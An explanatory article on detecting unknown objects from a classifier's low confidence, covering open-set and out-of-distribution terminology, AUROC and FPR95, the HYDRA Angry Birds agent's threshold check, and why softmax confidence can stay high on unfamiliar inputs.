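# Detecting unknown objects from a recogniser's low confidence

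## Fixed lists of object types and objects outside them

An object recogniser is a trained model that assigns an object in view to one of a fixed list of types. Robots, driverless cars and game-playing programs use recognisers to turn images into information they can plan with. Most of these systems eventually encounter an *unknown object*, one whose type is not on the list, and the recogniser assigns it a listed type anyway. One way to catch this mistake with little extra computation is to check the probability the recogniser gives for its answer and treat a low value as a sign that the object may be unknown.

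Engineers build a recogniser by collecting images, labelling each with a type from the list, and adjusting the model's parameters until it gives the correct label a high probability on most of the images. The listed types are the *known classes*. ImageNet-1k, the standard image collection for this work, has 1,000 of them. For each new image, the recogniser computes one raw number per known class and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 100%. It returns the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*. A recogniser trained on ImageNet-1k has no output for "something else", so it returns one of the thousand names for any photograph, even if the object is not on the list.

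This design rests on the closed-world assumption (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*), which is that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases where the assumption fails, a new disease in a medical image and a new species in a wildlife photograph. An ordinary classifier labels each as a disease or species already on its list. Stronger models have not removed the problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) points out that OOD detection (deciding whether an input differs in kind from the training data) is still not an integral part of leading image classifiers. People working from a fixed list make a similar error. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 2,597 ImageNet-1k test images that an earlier relabelling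 effort had left without a class, and found that 655 showed something outside the thousand classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, which had been labelled "electric ray".

Vision-language models such as CLIP match images against a list of class names. The user writes the list and can change it at will, but the model still picks from the names on it. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, therefore define an unknown input for such a model as one that belongs to none of the classes the user supplied, whether or not the model's training data included such inputs.

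### From a wrong name to a wrong action

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors record the surroundings, and perception components, including the recogniser, turn the recording into concepts the system can reason about. Planning components use a model of the world to predict possible futures and choose a course of action, which low-level controllers carry out. In a simple design, the planner receives only an object's name and position, not the image. It then relies on what the world model holds about objects with that name, such as how heavy they are, whether they move and what happens when something hits them.

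When a recogniser gives an unknown object a familiar label, the resulting failure can appear many actions later. In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) recorded an agent building a pogo stick in a modified version of Minecraft, a task of roughly 60 actions that includes tapping a tree for rubber. If some of the trees gave no rubber, the agent would have to change several steps of its plan, chopping those trees for wood and fixing the tap to another. But if a recogniser labelled the barren species as the familiar one, the plan would stay the same, and the agent would craft the tap, fix it to a barren tree and get no rubber.

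Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, have a name for this situation. Their framework separates the world, the agent's observation of the world, and the agent's internal state. A state of the world w′ is a *world novelty* if

min D(w, w′) > δ,

where w runs over every state the agent has experienced, D measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and δ is the largest difference that still counts as "the same". *Observation novelty* applies the same test to what the sensors deliver. *Agent novelty* is a matter of the agent's own processing: the agent either cannot map the observation to any of its internal states or maps it to a special state reserved for new things. An object that the recogniser assigns to the wrong known class does not qualify. It is an *ignored novelty*, new in the world and perhaps new on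 camera, yet ordinary as far as the agent's internal state goes.

Ignoring a novelty can be harmless. Boult and colleagues tested agents on CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright, and found that an agent planning with the wrong value for gravity did as well as one with the right value. An *imperceptible novelty* is a change in the world that doesn't show up in the observation, so no score computed from an image can detect it.

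The recogniser already computes a confidence for each object, and low values can be used to turn ignored novelty into agent novelty. The agent's designers first run the recogniser on *canonical cases*, which are scenes of the kind they planned for that contain only known classes. They then set a *confidence threshold* that the objects in these scenes meet. In use, the agent flags any object whose confidence falls below the threshold as possibly unknown.

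HYDRA, an agent that plays Angry Birds, uses this rule. The rule needs no examples of unknown objects and almost no extra computation. Its main weakness is that an unknown object can also score high, because the probabilities only show how likely each listed class is relative to the others.

### New types, new conditions, new behaviour and rare events

A recogniser's confidence can drop for reasons unrelated to a new type of object, and it can stay the same even when a scene is very surprising.

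Fog, darkness and a new camera all change how a familiar object looks. Researchers call this *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the probability p(y|x) that a given input deserves a given label stays the same. The appearance of a new type of object is a *semantic shift*, because the set of correct labels changes. A pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian, so an agent that reports a new type of object is mistaken. Hodge and colleagues list several causes of covariate shift in autonomous systems, including night-time use of a vision model trained on daytime images, more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, a camera that produces blurred images and a sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate. *ClusterMine* (2025) describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shifts and robust to covariate shifts, and cites recent evidence that existing supervised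 detectors fall short of this. The ideal does not suit every application. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification, where users may want a model to reject any input that differs from its training data, whether the shift is semantic or covariate.

An object's behaviour can also change while its appearance stays the same. Holder and colleagues present a classification of novelties from SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. The classification has eight types, and new objects are only one of them. They illustrate the types with chess. In one variant, capturing an opponent's piece also removes the capturing agent's own piece. In another, captured pieces re-enter the game after a delay. A recogniser would name every piece in either variant as confidently as before. To notice the change, the agent has to compare what happened with what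 it predicted.

Even that comparison can be hard. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander that steers by eight sensor readings. When they added noise to the readings, the best detector gave a corrupted moment a more suspicious score than a clean one in 99.9% of comparisons. When they altered the lander's motion only while its main engine was firing, the best detector did so in 63.6% of comparisons, and guessing would give 50%. That detector predicted the next state from the current state and the chosen action.

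Rare events are the remaining source of confusion. Feeney and colleagues distinguish a novelty, which suggests that the agent's model of the world needs revising, from an outlier, which the model already allows for, even if it seldom occurs. Hodge and colleagues use the example of traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car designed for the European market. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside that domain, but the model may never have learned it. The recogniser could easily give both signs a low probability, so confidence alone will not tell them apart. The rare European sign calls for more training images, but someone has to decide whether a car that meets the Chinese sign should be on that road at all.

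A familiar object can also turn up in an unexpected place. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, call this *contextual novelty*, such as a deer in a crowded city street. They contrast it with *absolute novelty*, such as a tiger to an agent that has never seen one, which is new whatever its surroundings. They also stress that novelty is relative to the agent, so a tiger is not novel to an agent that has seen tigers before. The confidence threshold is meant to detect absolute novelty. A good recogniser should identify the deer correctly and with high confidence, so the threshold will rightly not flag it.

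### Overlapping names for the task

Several research communities have worked on detecting unfamiliar inputs, but their terminology differs. Yang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to reconcile it. In their scheme, *anomaly detection* treats everything normal as a single group and looks for departures from it, which may be new types or just changes in appearance, such as a defect on a factory part. *Novelty detection* looks only for new types, usually to learn from them rather than to flag them as faults. Neither task requires the system to classify normal objects, but *open-set recognition* requires it to classify known objects correctly as well as reject unknown ones. *Outlier detection* starts with a complete dataset and picks out the odd items, for instance to clean the data before training.

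In classification, OOD detection is effectively the same task as open-set recognition, and the two differ mainly in how researchers test them. Open-set experiments usually split the classes of one dataset, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and using the other four as unknowns. OOD experiments usually take the unknowns from a second dataset, so a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles might have to reject pictures of house numbers. Miyai and colleagues judge that even this difference has effectively disappeared in work on vision-language models.

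Other surveys define these terms differently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines novelty detection as open-set recognition with a single known class, whereas Yang and colleagues allow several. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives the example of a system trained on horses, for which a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, the zebra would be the novelty. The term a paper uses is therefore a poor guide to the problem it solves. An agent like the one described above must keep naming known objects while rejecting unknown ones. This task is open-set recognition in the strict vocabulary and OOD detection in much of the current literature.

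### False alarms, misses and two summary measures

Suppose a household robot has a recogniser with four known classes (cup, bottle, bowl and can) and a confidence threshold of 0.80. The table lists ten objects in order of confidence, with invented scores.

| Object | On the list? | Recogniser's answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | yes | cup | 0.99 | accepted |
| Bottle | yes | bottle | 0.97 | accepted |
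| Vase | no | bottle | 0.96 | **miss** |
| Bowl | yes | bowl | 0.95 | accepted |
| Can | yes | can | 0.92 | accepted |
| Cup, half hidden | yes | cup | 0.81 | accepted |
| Candle | no | can | 0.78 | flagged |
| Bottle in shadow | yes | bottle | 0.64 | **false alarm** |
| Stapler | no | bowl | 0.55 | flagged |
| Glove | no | cup | 0.41 | flagged |

A *false alarm* is a known object flagged as unknown, here the bottle in shadow. A *miss* is an unknown object accepted as a known class, here the vase. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would remove the false alarm but make the candle a second miss. Which error matters more depends on the job. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset that includes an almond-sorting task, describes how a false alarm throws away a good item and a miss lets a contaminant or foreign object through.

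*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises how well a score separates known from unknown objects without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random unknown object gets a more suspicious score than a random known one. The table has six known objects and four unknown ones, which makes 24 pairs. The vase scores below two of the known objects, the candle below five, and the stapler and the glove below all six. So 19 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 79%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The lunar lander percentages above are also AUROCs.

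An agent has to use one particular threshold, though, and a detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at that threshold. Feeney and colleagues tested detectors on the Minecraft images with thresholds set to catch 95% of the novel ones. The detector with the best AUROC (74.5%) correctly passed only 9% of ordinary images, while a simpler detector with an AUROC of 68.9% passed 22%.

*FPR95* measures performance at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of known objects. It is the share of unknown objects that this threshold also accepts, so lower is better. The table has only six known objects, so accepting 95% of them means accepting all six, which requires lowering the threshold to 0.64. That threshold also accepts two of the four unknown objects, the vase and the candle, so the FPR95 is 50%. Results on real images can be this bad or worse. In the almond task of *ICONIC-444*,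 the detector with the best average result had an FPR95 of 57.6% on cigarette butts and 90.6% on wood pellets. On the 655 off-list ImageNet images, Rozumnyi and colleagues found no combination of classifier and detector with an FPR95 below 51%.

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", but papers differ on which objects count as positive. Rozumnyi and colleagues count known objects as positive, as does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), so a false positive is an unknown object that goes unflagged. This gives the FPR95 just defined. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), and Mittag and colleagues count unknown objects as positive. FPR95 is then the share of known objects wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones. In the table, catching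 all four unknown objects means flagging everything up to the vase's 0.96. That includes four of the six known objects, so FPR95 is 67%, compared with 50% under the first convention.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another and switch without explanation between the two conventions for which class counts as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as long as higher scores indicate the positive class. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same positive class.

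## An Angry Birds agent that flags low-confidence objects

Researchers at the Palo Alto Research Center built HYDRA, a planning agent meant to notice changes in its environment and adjust to them. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues describe it most fully in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023), and a revised version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. They adapted the agent to three environments: a three-dimensional version of CartPole, the Minecraft pogo-stick task, and Science Birds, an open-source clone of Angry Birds. Only the Science Birds version uses a recogniser's confidence to look for unknown objects.

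In Science Birds, the player launches birds from a slingshot to kill pigs sheltering in structures of wood, ice and stone. HYDRA chooses a shot by simulating it. Its model of the game contains rules for flight and collisions, and assumed values for things such as the strength of gravity, the health points of each pig and the damage a bird does to a block. Many of these values depend on an object's type, so the agent has to classify every object in a level before it can plan.

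In the experiments, HYDRA plays a series of levels, each counted as one episode. At some point the experimenters introduce a single change, which lasts for the rest of the series. The agent does not know when the change will come or what it will be.

### From an outline and a list of colours to a type

The agent needs little computer vision of its own because the game gives it a list of the objects in the scene. Xue, Pinto and colleagues describe the test environment in *Science Birds Novelty*. It offers both this list and a screenshot of 480 by 640 pixels. Each entry gives the corners of the object's outline, the percentage of each colour inside it, and an ID number for tracking the object. Xue and colleagues supplied the list because they wanted to test physical reasoning, and errors in computer vision can spoil such a test. HYDRA relies on the list. In an early description of the agent,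 *Model-Based Novelty Adaptation for Open-World AI*, Klenk, Piotrowski and colleagues say they did not use the raw pixels, although these were available.

HYDRA's recogniser therefore never has to find an object or separate it from the background. For each object, it receives a vector containing the number of corners in the outline, the area of the outline, and the colours with their percentages. Each colour is one of 256 in an 8-bit code, with three bits for red, three for green and two for blue. The vector omits the object's weight and how it moves.

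The recogniser itself is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It has a set of weights w_k and a constant b_k for each known class k, and it scores an object with vector x by computing

z_k = w_k · x + b_k.

A higher z_k is stronger evidence for class k, and the confidence is the largest of the 13 resulting probabilities.

Mohan and colleagues sampled 13,198 objects from ordinary levels, trained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%, about 2,640 objects. They report that the model recognised the 13 known types with 100% accuracy at a confidence threshold of 0.65. In play, HYDRA flags any object with a confidence below 0.65 as a likely novelty. An accepted object can still be somewhat ambiguous, because when the top type has a confidence of 0.65, the second most likely type can have up to 0.35.

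They do not explain how they chose 0.65. They also do not report results for other thresholds or the distribution of confidence on known objects, so it is unclear whether the known objects cleared the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin. If most of them scored above 0.99, a much higher threshold would have caused few false alarms and might have caught more unknown objects. A perfect result on a test set of this size also does not prove that false alarms never happen.

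It is also unclear what the confidence measures, because Mohan and colleagues call the model "multinomial" in one place and "one-versus-rest" in another. A multinomial model fits all 13 classes together. A one-versus-rest model consists of 13 separate yes-or-no classifiers, and scikit-learn, the software library they used, divides each classifier's probability by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. An object can therefore get a high confidence even when all 13 classifiers reject it. Suppose the red-bird classifier gives an object a 3% chance of being a red bird, and each of the other twelve gives its own class a 0.1% chance. The red bird's share of the total is then 0.03/0.042, or 71%, and the object passes as a red bird.

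The Minecraft version of HYDRA detects new object types without a confidence score or threshold. The environment supplies the type name of every object, and the agent looks it up in its inventory of known types. If the name is missing, the type is new. This check cannot confuse two objects that look alike, but it works only because the environment labels its objects, and camera images don't come with such labels.

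### Sixty test levels and one orange bird

Mohan and colleagues tested the unknown-object check in Science Birds on six kinds of level that introduce new objects or entities. The agent played ten levels of each kind, 60 in total. They report that the check detected novelty in all six kinds with 100% accuracy. However, they also report that in one level the recogniser classified a new orange bird as a red bird, and HYDRA did not report the novelty.

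These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the orange bird was one of the six kinds, the check found at most five of them, or 50 levels out of 60 if it missed the bird every time. The bird may have been a seventh kind left out of the count, or the check may have flagged something else in its levels. The published account doesn't resolve the discrepancy, and the 100% figure is weak evidence until someone does.

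Even a correct score of 60 out of 60 would be weaker evidence than it sounds. The recogniser's vector leaves out an object's position and surroundings, so ten levels containing the same new object probably produce ten very similar inputs, and the test is closer to six independent trials than to sixty. Every level in the test also contained a new object, so a check that always raised an alarm would have scored 100% too. The only evidence against frequent false alarms is the earlier result on the 13 known types.

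Mohan and colleagues do not explain why the recogniser missed the orange bird, but its design suggests a possible cause. A natural way to feed a list of colours to a logistic regression is to give each of the 256 colour codes its own entry in the vector. If no known object contains a certain shade of orange, the entry for that shade is 0 in every training example. They trained the model with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, so the best weight for an entry that is always 0 is exactly 0. The new shade would then add nothing to any class's score, and the recogniser would classify the bird by its outline, its area and any colours it shared with known objects. If the bird was shaped like a red bird, the recogniser could easily classify it as a red bird. The coarse colour code may also have contributed, by merging some of the orange with a shade found on red birds.

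The miss did little harm because the agent could still play the game, but that depended on how the new object behaved. Xue and colleagues provide sample novelties with the test environment. One is a new bird with the same physical parameters as a red bird, so an agent that mistook it for a red bird would still plan its shots correctly. Another is a block that matches wood in everything except its linear drag, which is 25 instead of 1. An agent that took this block for wood would simulate its motion wrongly in every level where it appeared.

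Xue and colleagues ran a competition with six teams in 2021 that gives some outside evidence of how well HYDRA noticed new objects. Each trial had up to ten ordinary games followed by 40 games with one novelty, and a trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent's first report came during a novel game. HYDRA correctly detected the novelty in 83% of trials, the highest share, but it was also the slowest, needing 9.86 novel games on average.

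The organisers scored each agent by multiplying its share of correctly detected trials by the average number of novel games left when it made its report. An agent that reported every novelty in the first game where it appeared would score 39. HYDRA scored 21.45 on the two new object types, an egg-shaped object that took 10,000 points from the player when hit and a bird that slid along the ground. CIMARRON, an agent from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, scored 36.40 on them. HYDRA's designers may have changed the recogniser between the contest and the 2023 paper, but an agent that reliably flagged new objects on sight, without earlier false alarms, would have scored far higher than 21.45.

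Some new objects look exactly like familiar ones but differ in a physical property such as mass, friction or bounciness. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021) studied such objects in Angry Birds. A player can detect the difference only by making the object move, and only some movements reveal it. Falling from a height, for example, does not reveal unusual friction. If no shot can reach or disturb the object, the player cannot detect the difference.

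The 2021 competition also included covariate shifts that could cause false alarms. In some levels the pigs were red, and in others the environment swapped the red and blue values in its colour lists.

### Two slower monitors and the rule for raising an alarm

HYDRA has two other novelty monitors, components that each check one expectation about the world. The *plan inconsistency* monitor compares what happened after a shot with what the agent's simulation predicted. Its general form is

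C = (1/|τ|) Σ_i γ^i ‖S_observed[i] − S_expected[i]‖,

where |τ| is the length of the recorded sequence, S[i] is the state of the game at step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Because γ^i shrinks as i grows, differences late in the sequence count for less. This keeps small errors that build up over time from dominating the score.

For Science Birds, Mohan and colleagues replaced this with a cruder score. Each shot adds 50 if the simulation mispredicts which pigs die, plus the difference between the bird's predicted and actual maximum height. They set the threshold at 10 to allow for inaccuracies in the agent's model, but a single wrong prediction about the pigs still exceeds it.

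The *reward divergence* monitor checks whether the agent's actions earn as many points as they used to. Mohan and colleagues trained a neural network on about 15,000 examples from ordinary levels to predict the reward r for taking action a in state s. The monitor outputs the size of the prediction error, |g(s, a) − r|, where g(s, a) is the network's prediction. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues point out in *Self-monitoring Adaptive AI Agents Operating in Open Worlds* that this monitor applies only where the environment supplies an explicit reward, such as a game score.

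The reward monitor could not have made up for the missed orange bird. Its AUROC on levels with that bird was 53.6%, barely better than guessing. It did no better on a new styrofoam block (53.6%) or on a new entity that teleports birds (53.0%). But it reached 90.9% when gravity stopped acting on birds and 85.5% when a magician turned objects into pigs. It seems to respond to changes that disrupt the agent's scoring, and a new object does not necessarily disrupt it.

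It is harder to judge whether the plan inconsistency monitor could have detected the bird. Mohan and colleagues tested that monitor in Science Birds on increased gravity and give no detection figures for new objects. If the orange bird flew and struck like a red one, the simulation would have matched the game and the monitor would not have flagged it.

HYDRA combines the three monitors with a fixed rule for each environment. In Science Birds, the agent declares a novelty if it detects even one unknown object. Otherwise, it does so only when plan inconsistency or reward divergence has exceeded its threshold for more than three consecutive episodes. A new object can therefore be detected as a novelty in the first level where it appears, while a change in gravity has to persist for at least four levels. In Minecraft, either a single unknown object or a plan inconsistency above the threshold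 is enough, with no waiting period. The CartPole version uses plan inconsistency alone. Mohan and colleagues tried several ways of combining the monitors before choosing these hand-written rules, and they leave more sophisticated ones to future work.

The difference in treatment makes sense if the recogniser almost never flags a known object. Simulations of a complicated game go wrong for many reasons, and waiting for several bad episodes in a row filters out some of the accidents. The unknown-object check has no such filter. A Science Birds level contains many blocks, pigs and birds, and a confidence of 0.64 on any one of them triggers the alarm. Under the competition's scoring, one such mistake during the ordinary games was enough to lose the trial. The approach therefore depends on the recogniser's perfect record on known objects, which comes from exceptionally clean data.

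### From listed outlines to camera images

Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that their recogniser is simple and that pixel input would require a more complex one, such as a convolutional neural network. They argue that the method would still work, because all types of classifiers estimate class probabilities, and an appropriate threshold on these can trigger novelty detection.

This description of the mechanism is close to correct. Some classifiers return only a label or an uncalibrated score, but most modern image classifiers return probabilities, and a designer can set a threshold on them. But an appropriate threshold exists only if unknown objects usually receive lower confidence than known ones, and the Science Birds result is weak evidence that they would in camera images.

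Science Birds makes the task easier because it separates each object from its surroundings and lists its colours without error. Two red birds therefore produce much the same vector, and known objects can all receive high confidence, so the designer can set the threshold well below their scores. Photographs of one type of object vary with lighting, angle and distance, and some show only part of it. A recogniser working from photographs will be less confident about some known objects, so the designer must either lower the threshold or accept more false alarms. Mohan and colleagues list sensing noise among the difficulties they did not study.

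The new objects were also easier to detect than many real ones, because Xue and colleagues designed them to be visually distinguishable from known objects. A robot in a kitchen or a car on a road may encounter unknown objects that look like known ones. The orange bird suggests that even a visible difference may not be enough if the recogniser's inputs or weights do not capture it.

The Minecraft task allows a rough comparison between symbolic data and images. Feeney and colleagues note that a new object is trivial to spot in the game's symbolic data, because its name has never appeared there. Spotting it in the rendered images is much harder. One of the detectors they tried on the images worked much as Mohan and colleagues propose. It averaged the probabilities from five convolutional networks trained on familiar scenes and used the largest average as the confidence.

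This detector's AUROC was 55.4%. When its threshold was set to catch 95% of the images containing something new, it also flagged every ordinary image. Feeney and colleagues also tried a stricter setting, at which 80% of flagged images would contain something new. There, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.1% of ordinary images but caught only 2.9% of the novel ones. Very low confidence was therefore a fairly reliable sign of something new in these images, but few new objects produced it.

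The two results are not directly comparable, because Feeney and colleagues' networks classified whole scenes, in which a new object could take up as little as 1% of the picture, whereas HYDRA's recogniser receives one object at a time. A system that first cropped each object out of the image might do considerably better. However, a game rendered the images without the blur or sensor noise of a real camera, so in that respect the test was easier than a real one. The result still shows that class probabilities and a free choice of threshold are not enough. HYDRA's success with a threshold of 0.65 probably owes more to the clean list of outlines and colours than to anything about classifiers in general.

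## What confidence measures and why unknown objects can score high

A recogniser computes its confidence by assuming that the object belongs to one of the known classes. The calculation doesn't test this assumption, so an object that fits no class can still score high.

### From logits to probabilities

Researchers call the recogniser's raw score z_k for class k a *logit*. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. To turn them into probabilities, most neural networks use the *softmax* function, which raises e to the power of each logit, making every value positive, and then divides by the total:

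p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)),

where K is the number of known classes. Dividing the probability of one class by that of another cancels the total and leaves

p_i / p_j = e^(z_i − z_j).

The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 8 and 7 give a confidence of 84%, and so do logits of −10, −12 and −13. If an object that matched all three classes well produced the first set and an object that matched none of them produced the second, we could not distinguish the two objects by their confidence.

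Training does not supply the missing information. Every training image belongs to a known class, and the network learns to raise the logit of the correct class relative to the rest. What it learns to estimate is the last factor in this product:

P(class k | image) = P(some known class | image) × P(class k | image, some known class).

Detecting unknown objects requires estimating the probability that an object belongs to any known class. Suppose an object has a 1% chance of belonging to any known class and a 0.9% chance of being a cup. A recogniser that perfectly estimated the probability of each class, assuming the object belonged to a known one, would report "cup" with 90% confidence, because 0.9% is 90% of 1%.

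*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings about softmax from papers published between 2016 and 2024, several of which object to treating its output as the model's confidence at all. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes how softmax gives an unknown object a high score for the most similar known class.

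The one-versus-rest model that HYDRA may use has the same problem when it divides its probabilities by their total. In the example below, each of three classifiers converts its logit z into a probability with the *sigmoid* function 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

| Class | Logit | One-versus-rest probability | After dividing by the total | Softmax of the same logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 4.7% | 66% | 67% |
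| B | −4 | 1.8% | 25% | 24% |
| C | −5 | 0.7% | 9% | 9% |

All three classifiers reject the object, and each assigns it a probability below 5%. After the division, class A has a confidence of 0.66, just above HYDRA's threshold of 0.65, so the agent accepts the object. The last two columns nearly agree because the sigmoid of a very negative logit is almost equal to e^z. Normalised one-versus-rest probabilities are therefore almost equal to softmax probabilities when every classifier firmly rejects an object.

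### Rising confidence far from the training data

One might still hope that confidence would fall as objects became less like anything in the training set. In many recognisers it eventually rises.

In a linear recogniser with no added constants, the logits are weighted sums of the input numbers, so multiplying every input number by ten also multiplies the logits by ten. An object with logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 has a confidence of 0.51, and a threshold of 0.65 would flag it. Multiplying its input numbers by ten gives logits of 10, 5 and 0 and raises the confidence to 0.99, even though the new input may be far from every training example.

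Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens in a large family of neural networks. A ReLU network applies the function max(0, t) between its layers, replacing negative values with zero. Each unit is then either off or linear, so the network as a whole divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Inside any one region, its logits are a linear function of the input plus constants:

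f(x) = Vx + a.

Their proof follows a straight line outwards from the origin through an input x. The regions are convex, so the line can cross each of them only once. Since there are finitely many, the line must at some point enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k for the scaled input αx is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k is the row of V for class k. The class with the largest slope v_k · x pulls ahead of the others without limit as α grows, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

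The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no region has two classes with identical rows in V. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that an ordinarily trained network is unlikely to violate. They conclude that no method that uses only the classifier's output, including a confidence threshold, can identify these inputs. Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't help either, because it reduces their slope but confidence still approaches certainty further out. The result does depend on the architecture, since they also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute their scores from distances to the training examples, give every class nearly equal probability far from those examples.

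A line of photographs cannot be infinitely long, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, and tested how far an input has to go in practice by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of ten types of animal and vehicle. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. When they clipped the pixels back into the permitted range, the MNIST network still gave more than 95% confidence to 98.7% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 network to 99.9%. The experiment shows that the problem exists within the range of valid images, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent would meet it, because a camera is unlikely to produce such noise.

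### Thresholds on separate yes-or-no outputs

An obvious fix for the three-class example is to skip the division and apply the threshold directly to the one-versus-rest probabilities. The highest is 4.7%, so any reasonable threshold would reject the object.

Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, built a text classifier on this principle. Its last layer has one sigmoid output per known class, and training pushes each output towards 1 for documents of its own class and towards 0 for all others. The classifier rejects a document if every output falls below the threshold for its class. The default threshold is 0.5. Shu and colleagues usually set it higher, using the spread of the outputs on each class's own training documents. They treat these outputs as half of a bell curve centred on 1, estimate its standard deviation σ_k, and set

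t_k = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ_k).

A class with σ_k = 0.1 gets a threshold of 0.7.

In one test, Shu and colleagues trained the classifier on five of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and tested it on all 20. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the five topics and the "reject" class. The classifier scored 75.9 with thresholds of 0.5 and 82.3 with fitted thresholds. OpenMax, a method that adds a reject option to a softmax network, scored 35.7. They did not test a plain softmax network with a confidence threshold, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from dropping the softmax division.

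In *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) came closer to isolating the effect of the output type by training the same image network with each kind of output. The gain depended heavily on the known classes. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Known classes | Unknown images | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, one-versus-rest |
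|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 64.2% | 67.0% |

Two weaknesses remain even where the repair helps. First, each classifier learns "the rest" only from the other known classes. The household robot's bottle classifier, for example, would learn to separate bottles from cups, bowls and cans. A tall shape with a narrow neck might be enough for that, so a vase with the same shape could also score high as a bottle.

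A linear one-versus-rest classifier also accepts everything on one side of a boundary, however far away. Its training examples fill only part of that region. Raising the threshold moves the boundary closer to them, but the region beyond them remains unbounded. When the logits in the linear example grow from 1, 0.5 and 0 to 10, 5 and 0, the first class's sigmoid output rises from 73% to 99.995%. One-versus-rest classification removes the forced choice among known classes, but confidence still grows with distance from the boundary.

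### The 2016 baseline

Given so many problems in principle, it is a little surprising how well a confidence threshold can work. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained ordinary softmax classifiers on images, text and speech, recorded the top probability for each test example and for examples from other sources, and calculated how well this probability separated the two groups. Researchers have since used their score as a baseline for many later methods.

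Their CIFAR-10 network separated its test images from photographs of scenes, such as rooms and landscapes, with an AUROC of 95%. A CIFAR-100 network reached 91% against the same scenes. An MNIST network reached 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets and 85% against characters from printed typefaces.

The MNIST network gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but the AUROC for noise was still 90% because real digits usually scored even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that a softmax probability is misleading on its own but useful when compared with the probabilities of familiar examples. An agent therefore cannot reuse one recogniser's threshold for another. HYDRA's threshold of 0.65, for example, would have accepted at least seven in ten of the noise images, given their average confidence of 91%.

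Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the score to separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. This makes the score useful for catching errors of any kind, but harder to use for an agent looking for new types of object, because a familiar object that is hard to classify also gets a low score.

### Missing familiar features

The usual explanation for these successes is that the network is less certain about things it has not seen. A more specific explanation, the *familiarity hypothesis*, is that confidence falls on unknown objects mainly because they lack features of the known classes, and that the presence of new features contributes little.

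A network first turns the image into a list of *features*, numbers that grow when certain patterns are present. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features. Training keeps the patterns that help to tell the known classes apart, such as fur, wheels or a beak. An unknown object tends to have fewer of these patterns, so its features are weaker overall and its logits smaller. Smaller logits are also closer together, so softmax turns them into more even probabilities. This is the reverse of the linear example. Dividing logits of 10, 5 and 0 by ten lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.51.

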